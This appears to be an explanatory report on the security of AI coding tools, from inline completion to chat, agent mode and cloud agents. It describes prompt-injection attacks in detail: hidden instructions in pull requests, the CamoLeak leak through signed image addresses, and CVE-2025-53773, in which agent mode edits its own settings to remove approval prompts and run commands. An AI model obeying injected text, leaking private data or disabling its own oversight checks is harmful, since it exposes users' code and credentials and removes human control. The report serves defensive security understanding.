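# Security of AI coding tools, from inline completion to agents that work on issues and pull requests

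## The four levels of AI coding assistance and what each can touch

AI coding tools use a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to help people write software. The first widely used tools suggested the next line of code inside a code editor. Later tools answered questions about a project, then edited files and ran commands on the developer's computer. Since 2025, some have worked through whole tasks on a remote machine and returned the finished change. Each step gave the tools more to read and more power to act, both of which are useful to an attacker.

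The most autonomous kind is already common. On GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, more than 40% of proposed changes in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. The figure comes from the annual report of GitHub, which sells such agents.

### How a change gets into a project

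A repository holds a project's files and their full history. Suppose a web shop keeps its code in a public repository, and customers whose passwords contain a plus sign cannot log in. Somebody reports this in an issue, a post attached to the repository. Anyone with an account can write an issue on a public project. A developer who takes up the report creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. When her fix is ready, she opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the branch into the main version and shows the proposed changes line by line.

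Merging a pull request requires write access (permission to change the repository), which outside contributors normally lack. Many projects also have a required approval, a rule that someone other than the author must approve a pull request before anyone can merge it.

Workflows are automated jobs that a repository defines, and they handle much of the routine work around a change, such as running the project's tests whenever a pull request arrives. GitHub's service for running workflows is GitHub Actions, and the machine that executes a job is the runner. A workflow that publishes a release or posts a comment needs a token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository or service with stated permissions. Anyone who steals a working token can do whatever it permits. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits potential damage by restricting the files, credentials and network a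 program can reach.

### One login bug at four levels

Inline completion came first. GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot, its AI assistant, on 29 June 2021. Copilot used the code the developer was working on as context to suggest whole lines or entire functions. At this level the developer has to find the login bug herself. She opens the right file, sees that a function turns plus signs into spaces before it compares passwords, and starts typing a correction. The tool then proposes the rest of the line. A later variant, next edit suggestions, also predicts where she will want to make her next change. According to GitHub (2025), she presses Tab once to go there and again to accept the edit. In both variants, the tool's suggestions change the code only if she accepts them.

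With chat, a developer can ask why passwords with a plus sign fail, and the reply explains the cause and shows corrected code. Chat can read code, issues and pull requests, but it does not change them itself. GitHub released Copilot Chat in public beta to business customers in July 2023 and to individual subscribers later that year, then made it generally available on 29 December (GitHub, 2023). In GitHub's announcement, an employee describes using it to look up terminal commands whose options are easy to forget, though the employee still has to run them.

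In agent mode, the tool carries out the task itself. Agent mode reached the test edition of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, on 6 February 2025, and GitHub (2025) began rolling it out in the stable edition on 3 April. *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) describes how it works in a loop. The editor sends the model a prompt containing the developer's request, a summary of the project's structure, some facts about the machine, and descriptions of the tools the model can call. These tools search the project, read files, run terminal commands, collect error messages and apply edits. The model's output names a tool, the editor runs it, and the result can go into the next prompt. For the login bug, the agent might search for the password check, edit it, run the tests, find that one fails because it was written for the old behaviour, and edit again.

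All of this happens on the developer's machine. Without a sandbox, a command the agent runs can access whatever she can. At launch, every terminal command needed her approval. The April release also let the agent fetch web pages and connect to external services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to AI systems, so text from outside the project could now reach the agent.

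A coding agent moves the loop off the developer's machine. OpenAI announced its agent, Codex, in May 2025, a week before GitHub announced its own, according to Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent*. GitHub (2025) opened its public preview on 19 May. The developer assigns the login issue to Copilot and turns to something else. The agent starts a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, explores the repository, changes the code and runs the tests. It pushes its work to a draft pull request and then requests her review. She can follow its work in session logs that GitHub keeps. All paying subscribers could use the agent from 25 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025). GitHub has since renamed it Copilot cloud agent. It can now also leave its work on a branch until someone wants a pull request, as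 GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explained.

When agent mode launched, the developer approved a command before it ran. A coding agent runs its commands first, and the developer reviews the result. That review can keep bad code out of the main version, but it cannot undo what the agent did while working. The environment has to contain that risk, which is one reason GitHub limits its agent to one repository and one branch. GitHub's documentation also describes automations that start the agent without a person assigning the task, for instance when somebody opens an issue. An agent set up this way is an event-triggered agent.

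The human checks described so far are default settings that customers can loosen. For the February 2026 release of Visual Studio Code, GitHub (2026) announced a switch in the chat box that approves all of the agent's steps automatically, and suggested pairing it with a terminal sandbox. A feature called Agent Merge can fix failing checks, respond to reviewers' comments and complete the merge, if the developer allows each of these, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026). GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets a required approval come from Copilot instead of a person.

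### Why the product name settles little

A company that has "approved Copilot" has approved all of these levels or only some, depending on its settings. GitHub has included chat alongside completion in every Copilot plan since chat became generally available. Since the spring of 2025, developers have switched between ask, edit and agent modes in a single view of the editor. If our developer types "fix the login bug" in ask mode, she gets an explanation, while in agent mode she gets edited files and executed commands. GitHub (2026) added the coding agent to a similar menu in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development program, in April 2026. She picks "Cloud" and describes the task, and the agent, running on remote infrastructure, creates an issue and a pull request.

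Brands cross the levels too. OpenAI used the name "Codex" for the model behind inline completion in 2021 and for a cloud agent four years later. Since February 2026, Copilot Business and Pro subscribers have been able to run Codex and Anthropic's Claude as agents inside GitHub and Visual Studio Code under their existing subscriptions (GitHub, 2026). By late October, according to GitHub (2026), the Copilot desktop app could run as many agents as a project needed, across several repositories, and return pull requests for review. Exposure therefore depends on the mode in use and its settings much more than on the brand.

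### Prompt injection and the three conditions for a leak

Most of the cases at the higher levels involve prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in material that a model reads and the model treats that text as an instruction. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, coined the term in 2022. A model receives the tool developer's instructions and the material to work on, such as an issue or a web page, as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which it processes text). The attack works because nothing in that sequence reliably marks where the instructions stop and the data begins.

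The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the comparison is dangerous. A properly built database query prevents SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, so the engine can never run the data. A language model doesn't separate the two; it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark untrusted passages, scan for suspicious wording, or train models to give priority to instructions from the right source. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder, but that there is a good chance none will ever stop them completely.

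He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that people without those privileges can persuade to act for them. In the worst case, an attacker can do anything that direct access to the helper's tools would allow. The dependable protections are therefore ordinary software limits on what the system can do, and a model reading a stranger's text should hold no more privileges than the stranger. Coding tools easily break this rule. The agent that reads the login bug report may be able to run commands and push code, even if the person who filed the report has no rights over the repository.

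Theft of data needs a particular combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions:

- access to private data, such as a private repository or a token;
- exposure to text that an outsider can write, such as an issue on a public project;
- a channel out, meaning some way to send data to where the outsider can read it.

Stolen data can leave through a request to a web server, an image that loads from an address containing the data, or a link that the user clicks. Willison's example from software development is GitHub's own MCP server, which met all three conditions because it let a connected assistant read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests. Vendors have fixed most of the leaks he lists by closing the outbound channel. That works for one product, but a user who combines tools from several sources can unknowingly recreate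 all three conditions. He has little faith in products that promise to filter out attacks. Even catching 95% of them would fail by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through.

These conditions apply only to leaks. An injected instruction can make an agent delete files or plant a flaw in the code if the agent reads outside text and has a tool that can act, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

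### Five questions, and the answers for inline completion

Five questions bring out where the levels differ:

1. Who can write the text the model reads?
2. What can the tool do?
3. Whose credentials does it hold?
4. Who starts it?
5. Who checks before its action takes effect?

For inline completion, the model reads the code around the cursor and other context from the editor. The developer and her colleagues wrote most of it, but a project also contains code copied from elsewhere or contributed by outsiders. Outsiders also influence the model indirectly through its training data, which includes billions of lines of public source code, according to GitHub's archived product page. Anyone could have written that code. It can shape what the tool suggests to all users, but it does not let an attacker send input to the model while it works on a particular project.

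The tool can only show text. It cannot save a file, run a command or open a web page. A hosted product sends the surrounding code to the vendor's servers, possibly including a password that someone left in the file. Users have to trust the vendor with that data, but sending it gives a third party no way to collect it.

The editor extension signs in to the completion service with the developer's account, but the model has no tool to use that sign-in or any token on the developer's machine. An injected instruction therefore could not make the model act with the developer's privileges.

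The developer triggers inline completion by typing. Suggestions appear without a request, but only while she is working in the file, so an outsider cannot trigger them by posting an issue.

The developer also reviews the suggestion before it has any effect. If she accepts the corrected password check, it becomes part of her own change and goes through the same tests and required approval as code she typed by hand. Her review may not be careful, though, since accepting takes one keystroke and the tool is sold on speed.

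Inline completion may meet Willison's conditions of access to private data and, occasionally, exposure to an outsider's text, but it has no way to send data out. The remaining danger is that the developer accepts insecure code it suggests.

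## Inline completion: the experiments on insecure suggestions

In the summer of 2021, while Copilot was still a technical preview, Pearce, Ahmad and three colleagues tested how often its suggestions were insecure (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). They wrote 89 short programs, each with a gap for Copilot to fill where a hasty programmer could easily introduce a known weakness. One program, for example, needed code to remove an email address from a mailing-list database, and another needed code to store a new user's password. Most of the weaknesses came from the annual "top 25" list of MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues software flaws.

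Copilot offered up to 25 completions per gap. After the researchers removed duplicates and code that would not compile, 1,689 programs remained, and about 40% of them were vulnerable. In the main set of 54 scenarios, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

The rate of insecure completions varied widely by task. Only 12 of 63 completions let a visitor's text run as code in a web page, but 40 of 61 completions protected passwords poorly, often with MD5, a scrambling method that cryptographers had already broken. Pearce and colleagues point out that a language model produces the most likely continuation of the code before it, which may not be the best. Outdated methods such as MD5 are common in public code.

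The researchers checked the programs with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known patterns of flaws, and inspected by hand what it could not assess. They looked only for the weakness being tested in each program, and they counted a completion as safe if it broke off before the dangerous step. Both choices lower the 40% figure. But the researchers deliberately picked risky situations, so the figure does not estimate the rate in everyday programming. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on ordinary programming exercises in which about 2% of Copilot's output contained a weakness.

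### Later versions of Copilot and newer models

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the experiment on a newer version of Copilot, using 29 scenarios. The share of completions that were vulnerable fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. In the mailing-list scenario, it fell from 8 of 12 to none of 16, but in a scenario that asked for a function to save a message to a database, it rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27. The comparison is rough because the team also used a newer version of CodeQL and a stricter rule for removing duplicates.

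More recent studies test the models directly, outside any editor. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks that could each be done securely or insecurely. The models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode tested eleven new models for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tests, and six of the eleven passed between 50% and 53%. Veracode reports an average pass rate of 56% for all models since testing began, compared with 55% in its first report.

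Veracode profits from worry about insecure code, but academic results support the same conclusion. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, describes BaxBench, a benchmark that runs real attacks against server programs written by models. The attacks succeed on around half of the programs that otherwise work correctly. Neither Veracode's test nor BaxBench measures inline completion directly. Inline suggestions have to appear almost at once, so editors often use smaller, specialised models, which may do better or worse than GPT-5.5.

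Insecure suggestions reach real projects. Fu and colleagues collected Copilot-written code from GitHub for *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023). More than 35% of the snippets contained a weakness, according to an early result quoted by Majdinasab and colleagues. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a later analysis of 7,703 files whose authors attributed them to AI tools. It found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. Counting by snippet and counting by file give different rates, and neither rate can be used to tell how often people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

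### A database query from suggestion to live site

Suppose the developer of the web shop is writing the function that looks up a customer by the email address typed into the login form. She types the function's name and pauses. The tool then suggests, in grey text, a line that builds the database query by joining three strings: the beginning of the command, whatever the visitor typed, and the end of the command. Her file has not changed yet, and if she keeps typing, the suggestion disappears and the shop is as safe as before.

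Instead she presses Tab. The line is now on her branch, where no customer can reach it. She runs the tests, which log in with ordinary addresses, and they pass. A colleague reviews the pull request, sees a query that does what it should, and approves it. Someone merges the change, and a workflow deploys it to the live site.

The flaw can do harm only at this point, when the login form becomes open to SQL injection. The shop's server sends the command under its own database account, so a visitor may be able to read or change other customers' records. The trust boundary between a visitor's input and the shop's own commands has failed. A query that keeps the two separate would have been no harder to write.

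The attacker never interacted with the coding tool, and a developer who typed the same line from memory would have created the same vulnerability. The tool makes the shop less secure only if developers who use it let more vulnerable lines into the code than developers who don't.

### Two user studies with different answers

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, recruited 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot at the time, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. Participants had up to two hours to write short functions in Python, JavaScript and C, such as one that encrypts a message or one that opens files only from a permitted folder.

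On four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, a smaller share of the assisted group wrote secure code. One of these tasks, which closely resembled the shop's query, was to add a student's name and age to a database. In the assisted group, 36% left their function open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the unassisted group. Assisted participants were also more confident, on average, that their code was secure.

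These percentages are based on very few people. The control group had 14 people, so 7% is one person. The paper's own table of outcomes puts three of the 14 (21%) in the insecure category for the database task. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Sandoval and colleagues reached a more reassuring result. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list. Half of them saw inline suggestions from a Codex model, in grey text at the cursor as in Copilot. Three of the researchers then read every submission for security bugs. The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line on average. For functions that compiled, the researchers could also rule out, at the usual level of significance, that the assisted group's rate was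 more than 10% above the control group's. They borrowed the 10% margin from medical trials and acknowledge that it is a judgement call. The assisted group did slightly worse when bugs were counted by function, with 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function compared with 2.09 in the control group.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sandoval's participants worked only in C, where the difficulty is keeping track of memory and people make many mistakes with or without help. Perry's team also found no clear difference in security on their one C task. The gap appeared on tasks where the secure answer depends on knowing which library or option to choose. The assistant often supplied code that worked but used an unsafe library or missed a special case. Participants who solved the file-access task securely tended to know the necessary step already or find it on the web, and Perry's team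 suspects that people with an assistant searched less.

The tools also differed. Perry's participants typed requests into a separate panel and copied the answers into their code, which is closer to chat than to inline completion. The suggestions in Sandoval's *Lost at C* were at most 64 tokens long, or a few lines. *Lost at C* is therefore the better evidence on inline completion, although Perry's study tells us more about the kind of code a web shop needs. Neither study tested inline suggestions of insecure database queries.

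### How closely people read before they accept

Sandoval and colleagues traced each bug in the assisted group's code to its origin. Participants had typed 63% of the bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted. Since participants had typed about 60% of the code, a suggested line was roughly as likely to contain a bug as a typed one. In more than half of the cases where the bug came from a suggestion, the participant had edited the suggestion without removing the bug.

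Perry and colleagues describe a participant whose experience was similar to the shop developer's. The assistant suggested a function for signing messages that was missing one line and would not run. The participant worked out what was missing, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the code, which was still insecure. The tests checked only the function's intended behavior, not what an attacker might do. Across the study, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

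The best evidence on how people review suggestions comes from a survey of 269 users of next edit suggestions, a later variant of inline completion, reported in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Of the respondents, 64% were professional developers. Only 28.6% said they always review suggestions thoroughly, while 32.0% said they skim them or rarely check. Most (57.2%) focus on whether the code works, and 12.3% explicitly check its security. More than half (55.0%) accept suggestions because the code looks "clean". People tend to overstate their diligence, so their actual habits may be worse.

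None of these studies measured whether people read long suggestions less closely. In the same survey, 37.9% said they accept code without review to avoid typing something complex or lengthy. This suggests that people review long or complex code less carefully, but the answers are self-reported. The paper also reports that users accept 69% of insecure edits that follow a run of good ones, but the researchers simulated the developer, so the figure measures how often the model produced an insecure edit.

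Requiring a developer to press Tab thus keeps a tool from acting on its own, but offers only weak protection against a plausible suggestion that contains a vulnerability. The shop can also have a workflow scan every pull request, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In Pearce's experiment, CodeQL automatically found insecure database queries, and it can do so whoever wrote them. It works less well on other code. Sandoval and colleagues gave up on it for their C programs because it missed too many bugs and raised too many false alarms.

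### Nearby code, planted code and leaked secrets

The code already in a file strongly influences what the tool suggests next. Pearce and colleagues tested this with a single database task. In the original version, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When they added another database function with the same flaw above the code to be completed, 17 of 18 completions were vulnerable. When the added function was safe, none of the 18 were. Smaller changes had smaller and sometimes odd effects. When they added a comment claiming that someone had fixed an injection flaw, 12 of 25 completions were vulnerable, though with so few completions, part of the increase may be chance.

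An old flaw in the shop's code therefore makes a new one more likely. Other researchers tested Copilot at places in real C and C++ projects where people had once introduced a vulnerability, and it repeated the mistake in about 33% of cases, according to *Developers and Generative AI* (2026). For bugs in general, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that several models produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones when completing single lines in error-prone code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in agents that run on the latest models.

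All these flaws got into the code by accident, but an attacker could also plant them. In training-data poisoning, an attacker publishes code with an insecure pattern, hoping that a vendor will train a model on it and that the model will then suggest the pattern to strangers. This attack crosses the trust boundary between public code, which anyone can write, and the vendor's training set. The attacker cannot choose which project receives the bad suggestion, and a developer still has to accept it. An attacker could target one project more precisely by getting a flawed function merged into it, because the tool would then read that function as nearby code. The experiments above show that accidental flaws spread in this way, but they did not test how well a deliberate attack would work.

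Training data also contains passwords and access keys that programmers have left in public code, and a model can memorise them and reproduce them in a suggestion. Majdinasab and colleagues cite a study that found more than 2,000 hard-coded credentials in code generated by Copilot. Anyone could already have found a key in a public repository, but a model can show it to people who never looked for it.

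A hosted tool has to send code to its provider before it can suggest anything, so the user's choice to accept or reject a suggestion does not protect that code. GitHub did not disclose how Copilot's 2021 preview chose what to upload. Sandoval's imitation of Copilot waited until the user had stopped typing for three quarters of a second, then sent up to 1,800 tokens (roughly 7,000 characters) from before the cursor.

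Next edit suggestions draw on much more, including recently viewed files and edits the developer has undone. Lyu and colleagues describe an incident in Cursor, an AI code editor, in which a developer briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key in plain text elsewhere in the project. It kept doing so after the developer put the file on the exclusion list, because the list applied to the project's index but not to the record of recently viewed files. When the researchers recreated such situations in four editors, a secret from a viewed file appeared in a suggestion in 31 of 40 trials, and a password that the developer had typed and then deleted reappeared in 36 of 40. If the shop's developer accepts such a suggestion and her change is merged into the public repository, anyone can read the secret.

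## Chat: the CamoLeak flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat

In 2025, a security researcher showed that GitHub Copilot Chat could leak private code merely by displaying an answer. The flaw, CamoLeak, affected the question-and-answer assistant on GitHub's website, which cannot edit files or run commands. GitHub also uses the name Copilot Chat for agent mode in code editors, which can do both.

### Discovery, severity score and identifier

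Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found the flaw in June 2025. He reported it through HackerOne, a platform that passes such reports to companies, and GitHub told him it had fixed the problem as of 14 August. Legit Security published the details on 8 October in Mayraz's *CamoLeak*. The firm sells security tools to software companies, so it benefits from attention to such flaws.

The report gives CamoLeak a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in the top category, "critical". A CVSS score normally comes with a breakdown of the assumptions behind it, such as whether the victim has to do anything and whether the attacker can change data or only read it. Legit Security published no breakdown and did not say who assigned the score. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) lists a later flaw that could also disclose information,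 with a score of 6.5 based on a serious loss of confidentiality, no ability to change data, and a victim who has to take some action. CamoLeak also required the victim to act. Its higher score may reflect the control Mayraz gained over Copilot's answers, but outsiders cannot check this without a breakdown.

Legit Security's report also gives no CVE number, the identifier public catalogues use for a vulnerability. CVE-2025-59145, which sometimes appears next to the name CamoLeak, belongs to an unrelated attack. According to *CVE-2025-59145 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), someone took over a publisher's account in September 2025 and added malware to the JavaScript package color-name.

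### From a stranger's pull request to a leaked secret

Suppose the web shop's developer can also read her company's private repositories, one of which holds the payment code. A stranger opens a pull request on the shop's public repository and says it fixes the login bug. Its description also contains instructions for Copilot that GitHub's page does not display. The developer gets the usual notification, which doesn't reveal these instructions either. This meets the first of Willison's three conditions for a leak, exposure to text that an outsider can write.

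She opens the pull request and asks Copilot to explain it. Copilot reads the whole description, including the part she cannot see, and the model treats the stranger's instructions as part of her request. This breaks the trust boundary between her question and the material it concerns. Mayraz tested this by posting the pull request from one account and asking Copilot about it from another, and the instructions took effect for the second user.

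Copilot works with the permissions of whoever is asking. It needs them to answer questions about private code, but they also let it follow the stranger's instructions into repositories unrelated to the pull request. This is the second condition, access to private data. In one demonstration, Mayraz had Copilot retrieve the description of an unpatched vulnerability from an issue in a private project. In another, Copilot searched the victim's code for a key to Amazon's cloud service. The second boundary to fail is the one between the public project, where anyone can post, and the private projects that only the developer and her colleagues can read.

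The attacker still needs the third condition, a way to get the data out. Chat only writes an answer for the developer's browser to display, and has no tool for sending the payment code to an outsider. In Mayraz's first version, the answer contained a link with the private text in its address. If the developer clicked the link, her browser sent the text to his server. But she might notice something odd about the link, or simply not click it.

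A browser requests images as soon as it displays a page, without waiting for a click. To prevent data theft through these requests, GitHub's site tells the browser to refuse images from servers that GitHub does not own. When a project page includes an image from elsewhere, GitHub fetches it through a relay called Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. The signature should stop an attacker from making up a new address that contains stolen data.

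Mayraz found a way to extract private text using only image addresses that GitHub had signed. When the victim's browser requested the images in the answer, Camo forwarded the requests to Mayraz's server, and he could reconstruct the text from them. The developer would have leaked part of the payment code this way by reading an explanation of a bug fix. The signatures proved that the addresses came from GitHub but did not prevent an attacker from misusing them in a chat answer.

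Leaks through displayed answers were a familiar problem before CamoLeak. In June 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* described one in Copilot Chat for Visual Studio Code, calling it "yet another example" of a vulnerability he had already recorded in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. GitHub responded that year by stopping chat from showing images from untrusted domains. CamoLeak showed that this approach was weak because a trusted domain can itself pass requests on to an outsider.

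### What chat exposes that inline completion does not

Inline completion works mainly from what is in the editor, whereas chat on GitHub's website also retrieves material from elsewhere. According to GitHub's *Application card*, a document on the uses and limits of Copilot Chat, the assistant can gather further context from repository data stored on GitHub and, if an administrator allows it, from web searches. The assistant chooses much of what it reads to answer a developer's question. On a public project, strangers may have written some of that material for an assistant to read.

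Unlike inline completion, Copilot Chat could also use the developer's permissions to open other repositories, so a pull request on one project endangered the others she could access.

Her check also comes too late, because in CamoLeak the private text left while the browser was displaying the answer. Even if she read the answer carefully and decided it was nonsense, the attacker would already have the data.

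An assistant with read-only access can still leak private data if it has a way to send that data out. Copilot Chat did not have permission to change a repository, which companies often treat as the dangerous permission, but in CamoLeak the ordinary display of a web page was enough to get the data out.

### Pull request explanations that the author can influence

The same weakness affects code review even if no data leaks. When another user asked Copilot to explain a pull request, Mayraz's injected instruction made Copilot recommend a malicious package (a ready-made component that developers add to their projects). The user received the recommendation from Copilot, although the pull request's author had written it.

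Authors have always been able to describe their changes misleadingly, but a careful reviewer knows who wrote the description and compares it with the code. An explanation from Copilot looks like an independent second opinion, even if the author has steered it. Suppose the stranger's pull request fixes the login bug but also weakens the password check. An accurate explanation would point the developer to the weakened check, while a steered one could describe the change as routine and direct her attention elsewhere. She might then give the required approval based on an explanation the author had shaped.

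GitHub also has a separate feature that summarizes pull requests. When a user requests a summary, GitHub builds the prompt from the changed lines of code and returns a paragraph and a list of the main changes, with links to the relevant lines. The application card does not list the pull request author's description among the inputs, which should make the summary harder to steer than a chat answer. But the author also wrote the changed lines, including any comments and other text in them, and that wording can carry over into the summary. GitHub warns that offensive terms in a pull request may reappear there.

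Even without an attack, the summaries can be incomplete or out of date. They leave out any file with more than 400 added and deleted lines, so the largest part of a change may be missing. If the author adds code after the developer has requested a summary, the old one stays in place until someone requests another. The links to the code help only if the developer follows them. GitHub advises users to treat summaries as a supplement to their own understanding of the changes and to check them for accuracy before publishing.

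Mayraz showed that a pull request's author can steer Copilot Chat's explanation of it. He did not test how often this would lead a reviewer to approve a bad change, which probably depends on how many reviewers also read the code. A reviewer can safely use an explanation to decide where to start reading, but relying on it instead of reading the code is a security problem, particularly when she has no reason to trust the pull request's author.

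### The fix and what it left in place

Legit Security says GitHub fixed the flaw by turning off images in Copilot Chat completely. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August that it had disallowed using Camo to leak sensitive user information. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports both measures.

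Both measures block the route by which data leaves, which is the usual remedy for such leaks. The fix also stopped chat from showing users legitimate images.

The other two conditions remained, because Copilot still had to read strangers' pull requests to explain them and still needed the user's permissions to answer questions about private code. Turning off images doesn't prevent an attacker from steering Copilot's explanation or getting it to recommend a malicious package, since neither depends on sending data out. It also doesn't address Mayraz's first version of the attack, in which the victim clicks a link, and none of the published descriptions of the fix mention links.

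*How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (Zhade, 2025), a November post on GitHub's blog, sets out rules for all the agents that GitHub hosts. Under these rules, GitHub shows users which files an agent has drawn on and tries to remove invisible text before the agent receives it. The post doesn't mention CamoLeak, and its example is the coding agent, so it doesn't establish when chat received this protection. Removing hidden text would make the attack in the web shop easier to spot, since the developer could see everything the model receives. She would still have to read the whole description and recognise any injected instruction in the visible text before asking her question.

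Zhade also requires an agent to always work with the permissions of the user who started it. This rule stops a stranger from using Copilot to read the company's code from his own account. It would not have stopped CamoLeak, because Copilot never exceeded the victim's permissions. Under David C's stricter rule, which limits the model to the stranger's privileges, Copilot could have explained the public pull request but could not have opened the payment code in the same conversation. The stricter rule is less convenient, because a developer sometimes wants to compare an outside contribution with private code.

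Researchers have continued to find ways to inject instructions into Copilot and leak data through it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that a file's name could act as an instruction to Copilot Chat in agent mode, though not on every attempt. *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a version of Copilot that could read files outside the project folder without the user's approval, so an injected instruction could leak those files.

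### Limits on the damage

There is no public evidence that anyone used CamoLeak against a real victim. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes it as an incident and states in places that harm occurred. But the entry marks its text as AI-generated, and Legit Security's report describes only demonstrations.

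The attack also required a victim with access to valuable private data to ask Copilot a question while the instructions were in its context. A stranger could post the pull request but could not make Copilot read it. That requirement is an obstacle on a quiet project, but less so on a busy one, where explaining unfamiliar changes is one of the main uses of chat. Event-triggered agents remove the obstacle, and the later GitLost leak exposed an organisation's private repositories with no user present.

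The attacker could get only what the victim could read, so the same pull request could do much more harm to one victim than to another. There was little to steal from a volunteer with no private repositories, but a senior engineer might have access to most of her company's code.

Finally, chat could not change any code. A malicious package would enter the web shop only if the developer followed Copilot's recommendation and added it herself, and her change would still go through the project's tests and required approval. But if the private repository contains a working token with write access, an attacker who steals the token can change the code without Copilot.

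## Agent mode in the editor: the Copilot settings flaw of 2025

Chat on GitHub's website could leak anything the developer could read, but it could not edit files or run commands. Copilot's agent mode can do both on the developer's computer. In the summer of 2025, several researchers found that it could also edit the settings file that determined whether it had to ask the developer for permission.

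### The loop and the access it runs with

When the web shop's developer asks agent mode to fix the login bug, it reads the code, plans and makes a change, runs the tests, and uses their output to decide what to do next.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which the company's Security Lab announced on 25 August 2025, explains that the editor keeps each tool's output in the conversation it sends back to the model. An issue written by a stranger can therefore influence later steps of the task as well as the first.

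Without a sandbox, the agent's commands have all of the developer's access, which extends well beyond the shop's code. They can open her other projects and use the credentials stored on the machine, such as her GitHub sign-in, a key to the company's cloud service or a password for the live customer database. They also use her network connection, which may reach servers closed to outsiders.

Approving every step would be tedious, so the editor's designers let some tools run without approval. When GitHub's researcher examined agent mode in 2025, the agent could read files without approval but needed it to install an extension or call a tool on an MCP server. The settings flaw arose because the agent could also edit project files without approval.

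### CVE-2025-53773

In *GitHub Copilot: Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection*, Johann Rehberger (2025) reports that agent mode could create and change files in the project folder without approval. The editor showed the changes and offered to keep or undo them, but it had already saved them, so pressing "keep" did nothing, as GitHub's researcher also found.

Editing ordinary code this way does little harm until someone merges the change. But a project folder also contains configuration files, and the editor applies changes to some of them immediately. A setting in one of these files could turn off all of the agent's confirmation prompts. An attacker who got an injected instruction into the model's context could have the agent change that setting and then run commands on the developer's machine without asking for approval. The setting was experimental, but the standard release included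 it on Windows, macOS and Linux.

As in CamoLeak, Copilot failed to separate the developer's request from the material it concerned. It also failed to separate the files it was supposed to work on from the rules it was supposed to work under. Together, these failures let an attacker take full control of the computer. Rehberger demonstrated this by making Copilot download malware that connected the machine to a server he controlled. He also warned that an attacker could use this access to plant the same instructions in the developer's other projects, where they could reach her colleagues.

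Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Rehberger credits Ari Marzuk too, who apparently found it in parallel. Microsoft released the fix with its monthly security updates on 12 August.

The public record, GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, or "high". Unlike CamoLeak's score, this one comes with a breakdown. The attacker needs no privileges, the victim has to take some action, and the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in each case. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw a day after publication. The two scores are a poor guide to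 which level of tool is more dangerous, because CamoLeak scored 9.6 although it could only leak data, while this flaw gave an attacker control of the whole machine.

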